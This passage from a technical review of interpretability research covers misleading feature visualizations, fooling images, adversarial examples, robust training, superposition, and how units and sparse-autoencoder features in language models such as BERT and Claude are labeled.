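The constant k is larger than any activation of D or F. Suppose that k is 100 and that a photograph of a feather gives F = 12 and D = 3. The detector outputs 1, so B = max(0, 3 − 100) = 0 and C = max(0, 12 + 100 − 100) = 12, which makes A = 12. For a synthetic image with the same values of F and D, the detector outputs 0, so B = 3 and C = max(0, 12 − 100) = 0, which makes A = 3. The images in gradient ascent are synthetic, so A depends only on D during the search, and the result is a donut. To produce the Mona Lisa instead, Geirhos and colleagues replaced D with a new unit whose weights are the pixels of the painting.

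The detector classified 99.49 percent of new images correctly. Geirhos and colleagues then gave every unit in the last layer its own copy of the circuit, so that each class's unit produced another class's visualization. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146 to 68.744 percent, because of the detector's occasional errors. The detector was just as accurate when they switched off the 2017 method's random shifts and rotations, even though this changes the synthetic images considerably.

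Their other method needs no detector. In ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, synthetic images usually excite units far more than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues therefore added filters with thresholds so high that photographs never reach them. The term 10·max(0, −x₂ − 20) in the earlier two-channel example works the same way. All 512 units in the chosen layer then had almost the same visualization, and the network's accuracy did not change.

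The donut image correctly describes A as a function, because synthetic donuts excite A. But it is not faithful, because it does not show how A responds to photographs. This matters to an outside auditor, who could look for the added units or start the search from a photograph, where the detector outputs 1 and the gradient comes from the feather unit. However, starting from a photograph did not work against the high-threshold filters.

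Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a donut switch, but it could easily produce a unit with a strong response that occurs only for inputs very different from any photograph.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

To find out whether visualizations are also misleading in an ordinary network, Geirhos and colleagues devised what they call a sanity check. They applied it to the class units of Inception-V1, since everyone knows what those should respond to. They picked ten classes at random and made ten visualizations for each. In every layer, they measured how strongly the activations for two images correlate, for three kinds of pair:

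- two photographs of the same class
- two photographs of different classes
- a photograph and a visualization of the same class.

They then rescaled the results so that 1 is the average for photographs of the same class and 0 the average for photographs of different classes. A cat visualization that excites the same units as cat photographs would score close to 1.

Visualizations scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, the activations for a cat visualization differed from those for a cat photograph about as much as the activations for a photograph of an airplane or a pizza did. The score rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues found low scores even in layers that Olah and colleagues describe as responding to parts of objects. Low scores in only the earliest layers would not be a problem, because a visualization may well differ from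 photographs in its edges and textures.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unusual image would score as low as a visualization, using photographs from two other collections, one of which contains only objects outside the ImageNet classes. Two photographs of the same class from these collections had more similar activations than a photograph and a visualization did, except in the last few layers. So an ordinary change of subject or source can't explain the result, although visualizations may be much further from ImageNet photographs than those collections are.

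The check shows only that a visualization is not a typical activating input, which is narrower than Geirhos and colleagues' conclusion that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. The maximizing input of the linear readout was not typical either, yet it gave the weights exactly. Whether a visualization supports correct predictions is a separate question. Borowski and colleagues' participants predicted well above chance with synthetic images, though for channels inside the network and not for class units. Passing the check also does not prove that a visualization is faithful. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass, in a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, although the cow is irrelevant to the unit.

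Görgün and colleagues found a related problem when they fed class visualizations back into ResNet-50. The network assigned only 21 percent of the images made with the 2017 method, and 29 percent of those made with MACO, to the class whose raw score the search had maximized. This can happen when the scores of other classes rise too. The network assigned 99.9 percent of their own images, which imitate the activation statistics of real photographs, to the intended class. They also mapped the next-to-last layer's activations for five dog breeds. Photographs formed five separate clusters, but images made with the 2017 method landed at a single point for all five breeds, away from every photograph.

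*Feature Accentuation* (2024) introduces a newer method that passes the sanity check. The search starts from a photograph instead of noise and maximizes

activation − λ·(distance from the photograph's activations in an early layer).

On average, the activations for the resulting images correlated more closely with those for photographs of the class than the photographs' activations correlated with one another. Ordinary visualizations again did badly. However, the method's success is partly built in, because the search starts from a photograph and penalizes moving away from that photograph's activations.

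Natural-looking changes can still mislead. When the search raised the "school bus" score of an iguana photograph, the iguana came to resemble a bus, even though "school bus" was among the classes whose scores the original photograph lowered most. The method therefore adds a mask that shows changes only where the original photograph contributed to the activation.

*Feature Accentuation* also includes a prediction test, with photographs that strongly excite a unit but differ from its strongest natural examples. Participants chose which of two similar photographs would also excite the unit. They were right in 58.4 percent of trials with the new images, 55.9 percent with the strongest natural examples and 50.3 percent with no explanation. The paper reports a significant advantage (p = 0.021), but each average has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 2.5-point lead over natural examples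 is weak evidence.

### What the extremes of a function leave open

Even a perfect search finds only one point of a function, and Geirhos and colleagues prove that little can be inferred from it about the rest. They consider functions that take pixel values between 0 and 1 and output a number between 0 and 1. A viewer learns which inputs give the lowest and highest outputs, and what those outputs are, and must then guess the output for every other input.

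A viewer can always guess the value halfway between the lowest and the highest, which is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem is that no rule for guessing from these four facts can guarantee a smaller error, even if the viewer knows that the function is a neural network, or that it never falls when an input rises.

The proof uses only two functions of one variable x. Both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1. The first stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises steadily to 1, while the second rises steadily to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. At x = 0.5 one function is 0 and the other is 1, so any single guess of the value there is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

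The extremes of a convex function reveal more about its other values, because its graph can't rise above the straight line between any two of its points. But x and max(0, 2x − 1) are both convex and have the same minimum and maximum. At x = 0.5 they equal 0.5 and 0, so any guess is wrong by at least 0.25 for one of them, which is the bound Geirhos and colleagues prove for convex functions. At x = 0.7 they equal 0.7 and 0.4, so the viewer can't tell whether the value is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

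Linear functions fail too once there are two inputs. Let a and b lie between 0 and 1, and compare

f = 0.99a + 0.01b
g = 0.01a + 0.99b.

Both functions rise with a and with b, so both have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1). At (1, 0), however, f is 0.99 and g is 0.01. Suppose a measures how much of a dumbbell an image shows and b how much of an arm. Then a unit that computes f and a unit that computes g have the same maximizing image, a dumbbell with an arm, but the first responds almost fully to a dumbbell alone and the second hardly responds to it. The dumbbell images that Mordvintsev and colleagues published could have come from either kind of unit.

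The same problem arises with more inputs. The maximum of a linear function over such a box lies at a corner, where each input with a positive weight is 1 and each input with a negative weight is 0. The corner reveals the sign of every weight but not its size. Geirhos and colleagues use a different pair of functions, with extremes at (0, 1) and (1, 0). In their appendix, they say the viewer can recover the function when the minimum is at (0, 0), but f and g show that the viewer cannot do so when the maximum is at (1, 1).

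Earlier, the maximizing input of a linear readout revealed the weights because the search covered only inputs of a fixed length. Among inputs of length 1, f is largest near (1, 0.01) and g near (0.01, 1). A penalty on large inputs also works, since maximizing f − ½(a² + b²) gives exactly (0.99, 0.01). Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that regularization could make feature visualization work in the linear case.

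The theorem covers a viewer who knows only the extremes, but a researcher who watches the search can learn more. Even an unfinished search can distinguish f from g. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), five gradient steps of size 0.1 lead to (0.995, 0.505) for f and to (0.505, 0.995) for g.

### How far the theorem reaches

The worst-case theorem shows that the viewer's rule will fail for some function with the same extremes, but not that training ever produces that function. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often it does. They point out that their counterexamples are simple functions, which a network could easily learn.

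They also explain why the theorem is compatible with the 82 percent that Borowski and colleagues measured. The way people read the images may suit the units of Inception-V1. But for every unit that people read correctly, another possible unit has the same extremes and they would read it wrongly. No one yet knows how to tell in advance which kind a given unit is.

This is true, but it applies to almost any limited evidence about an unknown function. Geirhos and colleagues say that their argument extends to the strongest natural examples, with which participants reached 92 percent. So the theorem can't explain why photographs worked better or establish how far either method can be trusted on a real network. It shows that neither method is guaranteed to be reliable without further knowledge of the function, so any reliability has to come from the properties of trained networks.

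If simpler functions are easier to predict from their extremes, people should be better at predicting units that are closer to linear. Geirhos and colleagues report what they call preliminary evidence on this. For 84 units of Inception-V1 with human prediction scores, they measured how sharply the gradient changed direction at the start of a search from a photograph. People scored higher on units whose gradient changed direction less (a rank correlation of −0.36), but their scores had no relation to a second measure, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line.

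Natural examples also have weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues argue that when researchers collect every image that activates a unit above some threshold, many of the images barely exceed it, so a small change in the threshold can change much of the set and suggest a different meaning for the unit.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization for exploration but not for confirmation, and always together with other methods, such as looking at natural examples. The work on the captioning network followed this order, using synthetic images to form a suspicion and an edited photograph to confirm it. The equivalent test for the dumbbell unit is to measure its response to a photograph of a dumbbell without an arm, which corresponds to the point (1, 0).

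## Fooling images, and classifiers trained to resist small changes

The methods described so far make maximizing images recognizable by constraining the search. Another approach is to train the classifier differently and leave the search unconstrained. Plain gradient ascent on an ordinary image classifier tends to produce static or abstract patterns. On a classifier trained to keep its answer when its input changes slightly, the same procedure produces recognizable images of dogs, birds and insects. Researchers established the first result in 2014 and the second in 2019, on networks that are now old, and work from 2025 and 2026 has made the limits of this comparison clearer.

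### Images that mean nothing to people

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes a search for images that a classifier assigns to a chosen class with high confidence. The search used two classifiers. LeNet recognizes the handwritten digits of MNIST with an error rate of 0.94 percent. AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier of the time, gave the wrong top label for 42.6 percent of test photographs.

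Most of their searches used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradient. The algorithm stores the best image found so far for each class. At every step it picks a stored image, changes it at random and runs the classifier on the result. If the classifier gives the changed image a higher probability for some class than it gave the image stored for that class, the changed image replaces the stored one.

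They ran the algorithm in two search spaces. In one, every pixel could change independently, starting from random noise. In the other, a small formula computed each pixel's color from its position, which makes stripes, symmetry and repetition easy to produce. Such formulas can also produce pictures of recognizable objects. Visitors to a website had bred such pictures by repeatedly picking the ones they liked. AlexNet's top label for a picture often fit the name people had given it.

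Within 50 generations on MNIST, the pixel search found static that LeNet classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99 percent confidence. The formula search also quickly reached that confidence, with patterns of strokes that don't look like digits. ImageNet was harder. After 20,000 generations of the pixel search, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59 percent, although 45 classes had reached 99 percent. The formula search reached a median of 88.11 percent after 5,000 generations, about as high as for natural images. Gradient ascent on the class probability produced a third kind of image, also mostly unrecognizable, which the network classified with 99.99 percent confidence. Nguyen and colleagues call all of these fooling images.

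Many fooling images contained recognizable features of their class. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Images that LeNet classified as ones tended to contain vertical bars, and those it classified as twos tended to contain a horizontal bar in the lower half. Someone who knows the class name can often see which features made the classifier confident.

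Many images also repeated one element many times. When the researchers removed some of the copies by hand, the network's confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies had added evidence. They concluded that the network had mostly learned parts and textures. A network that had learned the overall structure of a fox should lose confidence when an image contains many pairs of fox ears. The images correctly showed what separates a class from the other classes but omitted most of the object.

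Some of these patterns also fooled other networks. A second AlexNet, trained from different random weights, gave the same top label to about 64 percent of the images evolved on the first, though both networks were at least 99 percent confident on only 6 percent. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different design, agreement fell to about a fifth of the images, still far above the one in a thousand expected by chance.

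### Why the confidence is so high

Training requires a classifier to estimate how likely each class is given an image, but not how likely the image itself is. Even a single logistic unit, which turns a score z into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), shows the consequence.

Suppose the unit separates cats from dogs by one measurement x, the pointedness of the ears. Cats average 1 on this scale and dogs average −1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and cats and dogs are equally common. The correct score is then z = 2x. An animal with x = 1.5 scores 3, so the unit gives "cat" a probability of 95 percent. Tripling the measurement to 4.5 raises the score to 9 and the probability to 99.99 percent, but among cats, a measurement of 4.5 is about 400 times rarer than one of 1.5. The unit's confidence therefore keeps growing as the input leaves the range of real cats.

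If every input is certain to be a cat or a dog, 99.99 percent is the correct output at 4.5. But static is neither, and the unit has no output for "neither".

The example also explains why so much of the object is missing. Cats and dogs both have four legs, so counting legs doesn't help separate them. The classifier will usually give the number of legs no weight, unless it helps cancel noise in another measurement, as channel two did in the linear example. When the number of legs has no weight, a search that maximizes the "cat" probability gains nothing by adding legs.

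Nguyen and colleagues give the same explanation for deep networks. In a high-dimensional space, the region a classifier assigns to a class can be much larger than the part occupied by real examples, so an image deep inside that region can be classified with high confidence even though it is far from every real example. They expected a model that also estimates the probability of the image to be harder to fool, because it could lower its confidence when that probability is low. In 2014 such models did not scale to ImageNet. The image generators used in later feature visualization supply this estimate to the search for a maximizing image, but leave the classifier unchanged.

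AlexNet's cat and dog classes were the hardest to fool with the formula search. ImageNet has many breeds, so an image gets a high probability for "Japanese spaniel" only if it scores high for that class and low for similar ones such as "Blenheim spaniel". This fits the logistic account, since the search has to include finer distinctions when classes are similar. The researchers also suggest that these classes may have been harder to fool because the network had seen more training images of cats and dogs.

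Nguyen and colleagues tested whether training a classifier on fooling images makes it harder to fool. They added the images to the dataset as a new class, trained a new network and ran the formula search again. On MNIST this didn't help. They repeated the cycle up to a 15th network, when fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, but the search still found new ones that the network classified with 99.99 percent confidence. On ImageNet, adding 9,000 fooling images cut the network's median confidence in the images the search found from 88.1 to 11.7 percent.

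The ImageNet result is weaker than it looks, because the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures from the breeding website into the "fooling" class, although it had never seen pictures like them. So it had learned to detect the style of formula-generated images, and that may not help against a search that produces images in another style.

### Relabeled images and invisible features

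Unlike fooling images, which are generated from scratch, adversarial examples start from natural images. An attacker changes the image so slightly that people see no difference, but the classifier's output changes completely. For example, a classifier may label an altered photograph of a lion "library". Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes use real information about the classes, though people can't see it. Many researchers had previously regarded such examples as accidents, caused by too little training data or by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

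They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labeled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change δ from a set Δ of small changes:

E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0, with the minimum taken over δ in Δ.

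A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second test. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't distinguish robust features from non-robust ones. A classifier trained this way can rely on a faint texture that predicts "cat" as much as on an equally predictive pair of ears.

To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, they ran the following experiment.

1. Take a training image, for example of a dog, and choose another class, for example "cat".
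2. Find a small change that makes an ordinary classifier label the image "cat". People still see a dog.
3. Store the changed image with the label "cat".
4. Do this for the whole training set, and train a new classifier from scratch on the result.
5. Test the new classifier on unchanged photographs with their correct labels.

Almost every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person. The table gives accuracy on the unchanged test photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and from a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

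| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, new label fixed for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed labels are the hardest test. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a classifier that relies on a dog's visible shape will call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The new classifier scored 43.7 percent on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10 percent, so it must have learned something from the invisible changes that also holds for unchanged photographs.

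Some of the noise in a maximizing image may faithfully reflect patterns that predict the class in natural photographs, but a person who can't see those patterns in photographs can't use them for prediction. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of a model that relies on such features can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

The experiment does not show that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues themselves report two objections. Gabriel Goh found that the randomly relabeled images still leak a little visible information about their new label, enough to account for a small part of the accuracy. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks, and a classifier trained on them learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", meaning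 blind spots of one set of weights, and distinguishes them from examples that exploit non-robust features.

Others dispute what the invisible features are. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), many of them may respond to small, highly predictive parts of visible things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which would make them less alien than the experiment suggests. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they should count as features at all, because a really useful feature should let a network learn good general representations from it alone, not only help it predict the labels of one task.

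### Training against the worst small change

If ordinary training picks up non-robust features because nothing discourages it, the training objective can be changed to discourage them. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss L, a measure of error. Robust training minimizes the average of the worst loss that a small change can cause:

minimize over θ: E[ max L(x + δ, y; θ) ], with the maximum taken over all δ of length at most ε.

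Here θ stands for the network's weights. For each training image, the procedure takes a few gradient steps on the pixels to find a change that raises the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image.

In the two-channel example, suppose the signal s now averages 2 for one class and −2 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1 around each average, while the disturbance n still has a standard deviation of 3. The readout x₁ − x₂ still removes the disturbance, and its sign gives the right class 97.7 percent of the time. But the change (−1, 1), which is small compared with the disturbance, lowers the readout by 2 and so cancels the average signal of the first class. An attacker who can make any change up to a length of 1.4 can reduce the accuracy to 50.8 percent.

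An attack of length ε can move a linear readout by ε times the length of its weight vector. Robust training therefore favors weights that separate the classes well relative to their length, and the difference between the class averages, (1, 0), does this best. For attacks of length 1.4, the best compromise is a weight vector of about (1, −0.5), which classifies 59.5 percent of inputs correctly under attack and 86.6 percent without one. For attacks of length 1.8, the best weights are close to (1, −0.1).

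So robust training turns the filter towards the pattern. The maximizing input of a given length turns with it, from (1, −1) towards the direction of a typical activating input, although the search is unchanged. The robust readout is less accurate because it no longer cancels all of the disturbance. Ilyas and colleagues prove a related theorem for two Gaussian classes, showing that robust training can bring the direction of the classifier's gradient closer to that of the line between the class averages.

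They also tested the idea on real images. For each training image, they took an unrelated picture and changed it until a robust classifier's last internal layer responded to it as it did to the training image. They then gave the changed picture the training image's label. The resulting images keep mainly the features that the robust classifier uses. Ordinary training on them, without any attacks, produced a classifier with substantial robustness.

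### The same search on two networks

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way with one trained to resist changes of length up to 3, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over the image, such a change amounts to about 2 of the usual 255 brightness levels per pixel. They then maximized individual units in the last layer before the class scores, using plain gradient ascent without a penalty, random shifts or a generator.

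For the ordinary network, the search easily found high activations, but the images looked meaningless and often still resembled the starting image. For the robust network, the search produced recognizable features, such as stripes or red limbs. It produced the same feature for a given unit whether it started from noise or from a photograph, and that feature was also visible in the test photographs that activated the unit most strongly. This agreement is evidence of faithfulness, though correctly predicting the unit's response to new photographs would be stronger evidence.

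The result is surprising because robust training controls the network's behavior only within a distance of 3 from the training images, while the search could go anywhere in image space. Robust training evidently changed the function far outside that region, though nothing in its objective guarantees this.

Engstrom and colleagues found the same difference without maximizing anything. They changed one photograph until its activations in that layer nearly matched those of a second, unrelated photograph. The changed image still looked like the first photograph when they used the ordinary network, but looked like the second when they used the robust one.

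Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, maximized class scores instead of units. They started each search from a random draw from a Gaussian distribution fitted to photographs of the class, which looks like a blurry patch of color, and let the image move a distance of up to 40 from it. This produced varied and fairly realistic images of the class. The starting image partly explains this, because it supplies typical colors and some layout. But when they started from photographs of other classes, the images still came to resemble the class whose score they maximized.

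The method could fill holes in photographs and turn rough sketches into animals. The classifier used to generate the images of ImageNet's 1,000 classes labeled only 45 percent of photographs correctly, so a classifier can evidently have recognizable maximizing images without being especially accurate.

### Where the resemblance fails

Recognizable images still reveal only what the classifier has learned. When Santurkar and colleagues trained a robust classifier to separate horses from zebras, one version associated "horse" with blue sky, and maximizing its "horse" score did not turn zebras into horses. Robust training had removed cues that people can't see, but blue sky remained because small changes to an image don't erase it. The resulting image was useful for diagnosing the classifier, even though it was wrong as a picture of a horse.

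Measures of image quality also gave conflicting results. The Inception Score is higher when another network labels the images confidently and they cover many classes. The ImageNet images scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. BigGAN did much better on this measure, scoring 7.4 against 36.0. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to produce high confidence in other networks too. Another classifier's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a maximizing image is realistic.

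Robust training greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs. On ImageNet, the robust ResNet-50 of Engstrom and colleagues classified 57.9 percent of them correctly, compared with 76.1 percent for the standard network. On photographs altered to cause errors, the robust network's accuracy was 35.2 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for the standard network. With only nine broad classes, robust training lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by less than 6 points.

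Robust classifiers have improved since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, with ordinary models. The most robust ImageNet model classified 78.8 percent of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 91.0 percent for the best ordinary ImageNet classifier tested. When an attacker could change every pixel value by up to 4 of 255 levels, the robust model's accuracy was 62.1 percent. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 2019 robust accuracy, because the 2019 attack had a different form.

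Part of that gap comes from differences in architecture. The 30 robust ImageNet models were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same architecture. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, the average gap was 14 points for the models whose architecture Bunzel could match exactly. These figures combine published results from different training recipes, so they don't fully isolate the effect of robust training. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

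Fooling images have not gone away either. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90 percent confidence. To sample this set, they started gradient ascent from random noise and stopped as soon as the confidence passed 90 percent. They then counted the directions in which the samples varied, using the participation ratio

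(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where the λs are the variances along the main axes. If all variances are equal, the ratio is the number of axes. For the covariance matrix in the linear example it is only 1.05, because those inputs vary almost entirely along one axis.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. The photographs of one class had a ratio of about 10, while the images that an ordinary network confidently assigned to that class had a ratio of about 3,060. The same contrast appeared on ImageNet and in CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The CLIP images had to reach a match score of 0.6, twice what natural images typically get for a simple caption. The images for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters both looked like noise.

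Salvatore and colleagues describe such a set as filling nearly all of image space, which goes too far. No image can belong to two classes with more than 90 percent confidence each, so ten classes can each take up at most a tenth of the space on average. Also, the random starting images already vary in every direction, so a search that barely moves them will return samples with a high ratio. The measurement supports the narrower claim that almost any noise image is close to one that an ordinary network confidently classifies as "cat".

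Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones, meaning those with higher accuracy under attack, had lower ratios, and the search had to move farther from the noise to reach the class. For the networks with the lowest ratios, the squared distance was about 600, more than the average of 512 between two random noise images. Even so, the most robust networks had ratios of about 250, far above the ratio of 10 for real photographs.

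Most of Salvatore and colleagues' samples still looked like noise. A network with 43 percent accuracy under attack produced no recognizable images. One with 71 percent produced recognizable horses, dogs and deer, which were among its classes with the lowest ratios. These results are less favorable than those from 2019, but the searches differed. Santurkar and colleagues started from the typical colors of a class and ran a fixed number of steps, whereas Salvatore and colleagues started from pure noise and stopped at the first confident image. A longer search might have made more samples recognizable.

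### Superposition as an explanation

Since 2025, several papers have traced adversarial examples to the way networks store features. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if only a few are active at a time. This is called superposition. The directions for the features can't all be at right angles, so reading off one feature also picks up a little of the others. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with every direction of length 1, the readout of feature j is

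aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over all other features i.

Suppose 100 features share 20 dimensions, and feature j overlaps with each of the other 99 by either 0.2 or −0.2. On a natural input, one other active feature of strength 1 shifts the readout of feature j by 0.2, which the network can learn to ignore. An attacker can instead change all 99 features by 0.05 each, with the signs chosen so that the effects add up. The readout then shifts by 99 × 0.05 × 0.2, or about 1. This combined change has a length of about 0.5, and a change of the same length to feature j alone would shift the readout by only 0.5.

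Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks easier to attack, using small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and robust training reduced the superposition. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they couldn't measure superposition directly, so they used the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder, reasoning that fewer overlapping features should be easier to reconstruct. This error was lower for more robust versions of the network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, objects that other differences between the networks could also affect the error, and that nobody has ruled them out.

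*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) makes a more limited claim, that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but not necessary for them. In the paper's small networks, the overlaps between features predicted the direction of successful attacks with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. The overlaps also explained when attacks transferred to another network. They transferred 98 percent of the time when the data forced both networks into the same arrangement of features, and 5 percent of the time when the data left the arrangement free.

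The evidence from vision transformers is mixed. Stevinson and colleagues reduced the last layer before the ten CIFAR-10 class scores to a few dimensions, then compared each attack's side effects on uninvolved classes with those predicted from the overlap between class directions. The correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions but only 0.16 with ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so overlap between the class directions in that layer can't be the main reason they work. Features in earlier layers may overlap too, but the experiments focus on the last layer, where the directions are known.

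Superposition and non-robust features may be compatible explanations. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that robust training makes a network drop its non-robust features, leaving fewer features to store and so less overlap. The paper supports this with a synthetic dataset in which the researchers chose which features would be robust.

The two explanations differ on what the noise in an ordinary classifier's maximizing image means. It could consist of non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class in natural photographs, or it could come from overlap and contain patterns for many unrelated features, which natural photographs rarely combine in a way that affects the class score. The relabeling experiment seems to favor non-robust features, since a classifier trained on the invisible changes could recognize real photographs. Gorton and Lewis reply that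 the changes would also teach a classifier useful features if they were interfering combinations of those features. To decide between the explanations, researchers would have to change the amount of superposition in a full-sized network while keeping its features the same, and Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing that.

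## Features in language models: strongest examples and optimized prompts

Researchers usually label a unit in a language model by running the model on a large collection of text, listing the passages that activate the unit most, and looking for something they share. If the top twenty passages all mention bridges, researchers call it a bridge unit. The same procedure works for a direction in activation space, and a second language model can look for what the passages share. Most labels rest on the strongest natural examples because synthesizing a maximizing input is much harder for text than for images.

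### One direction with several labels

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested whether such labels still hold on a different dataset. BERT is a Google language model, and the version they used turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, each the activation of one unit. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For each unit they studied, they read the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most.

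The top sentences for unit 221 differed between datasets, though the model was the same. On the Quora questions, the unit seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, its top sentences began with a date and reported an event. In the novels, some described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat.

Unit 221 was not unusual among the units the researchers examined, which showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four collections. The annotators didn't know whether they were reading top sentences or random ones. Both annotators of a set found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets from units, but in only 14 percent of the sets of random sentences. So the patterns were real properties of the sentences, but directions the researchers picked at random gave patterns just as often as units did, in 82 percent of sets. A clear theme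 among the top examples is therefore poor evidence that a direction has any special role in the model.

This happens partly because BERT places similar sentences close together and each collection occupies its own region of the space. Suppose that a direction measures the first of two coordinates, and that questions about songs cluster around (3, 5) and sentences with dates around (3, −5). Both clusters have a value of about 3 along that direction. If one collection contains only the first cluster and another only the second, the same direction will be labeled "songs" in one and "dates" in the other. The "grocery store" unit also responded to several kinds of image, but a single label covered them all.

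Some directions did have a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues split each collection into five groups by activation and counted how often particular words occurred in each group. For 1.9 percent of unit-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily through the five groups in every collection. Chance would produce a steady trend in one collection 1.7 percent of the time, and in four independent collections less than once in ten million. Counts over the whole range of activation reveal these relationships, but Bolukbasi and colleagues expect them to be hard to find in a list of top sentences, because those sentences usually have other things in common too.

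### Weak and middling activations

Single units are often a bad choice of what to label. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and they used a sparse autoencoder to look for something better. Like the autoencoders for image networks described earlier, it approximates a layer's activations x by a sum of features:

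x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x)·dᵢ.

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, b is a constant, and fᵢ(x) is the feature's activation, a linear readout of x with negative values set to zero. This decomposition produced 4,096 features from a layer of 512 units.

Bricken and colleagues warn that many units with several meanings appear to have just one when people look only at the top examples. They therefore divided the range between zero and the highest activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled texts from each. One of the researchers scored 412 intervals without knowing which came from features and which from units. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for units. Anything above about 8 counted as quite interpretable, and 0 meant that the annotator could not form a guess. Even for features, texts from the higher intervals fit the proposed label better than texts from the lower ones.

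Bricken and colleagues also changed how a language model tests labels. In their version, Claude reads examples, writes a label and uses it to predict activations on new text. An earlier method scored such predictions on a mixture of top examples and random text. Since a sparse feature is inactive on most random text, that score mainly measures whether the label can separate strong activation from none. Bricken and colleagues included texts from the whole range of activation levels, and Claude still predicted the activations of features better than those of units.

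One feature responds to Arabic script, which a program can recognize from the characters, so the feature's fit to the script can be measured exactly. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active. This share rises to 98 percent when the activation is above 5 and falls to 25 percent when the feature is barely active. Even 25 percent is about 190 times the share in the training text, so a weak activation makes Arabic script much more likely, although most weak activations occur on other text.

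A feature can also be inactive when the concept named by its label is present. In a sample of texts, the Arabic feature was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article. A different feature was active in exactly those places. A feature's top examples can't reveal such gaps, because they include only texts on which the feature is active.

Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in public use, using autoencoders with up to 34 million features. For each of four features with straightforward labels, another Claude model rated about a thousand activating texts from 0 (the label is irrelevant) to 3 (the label identifies the text cleanly). Texts with strong activations fit the labels well, and the fit worsened as activation fell. The best-known of the four responded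 most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly to similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. Another feature, for transit infrastructure, responded weakly to mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use.

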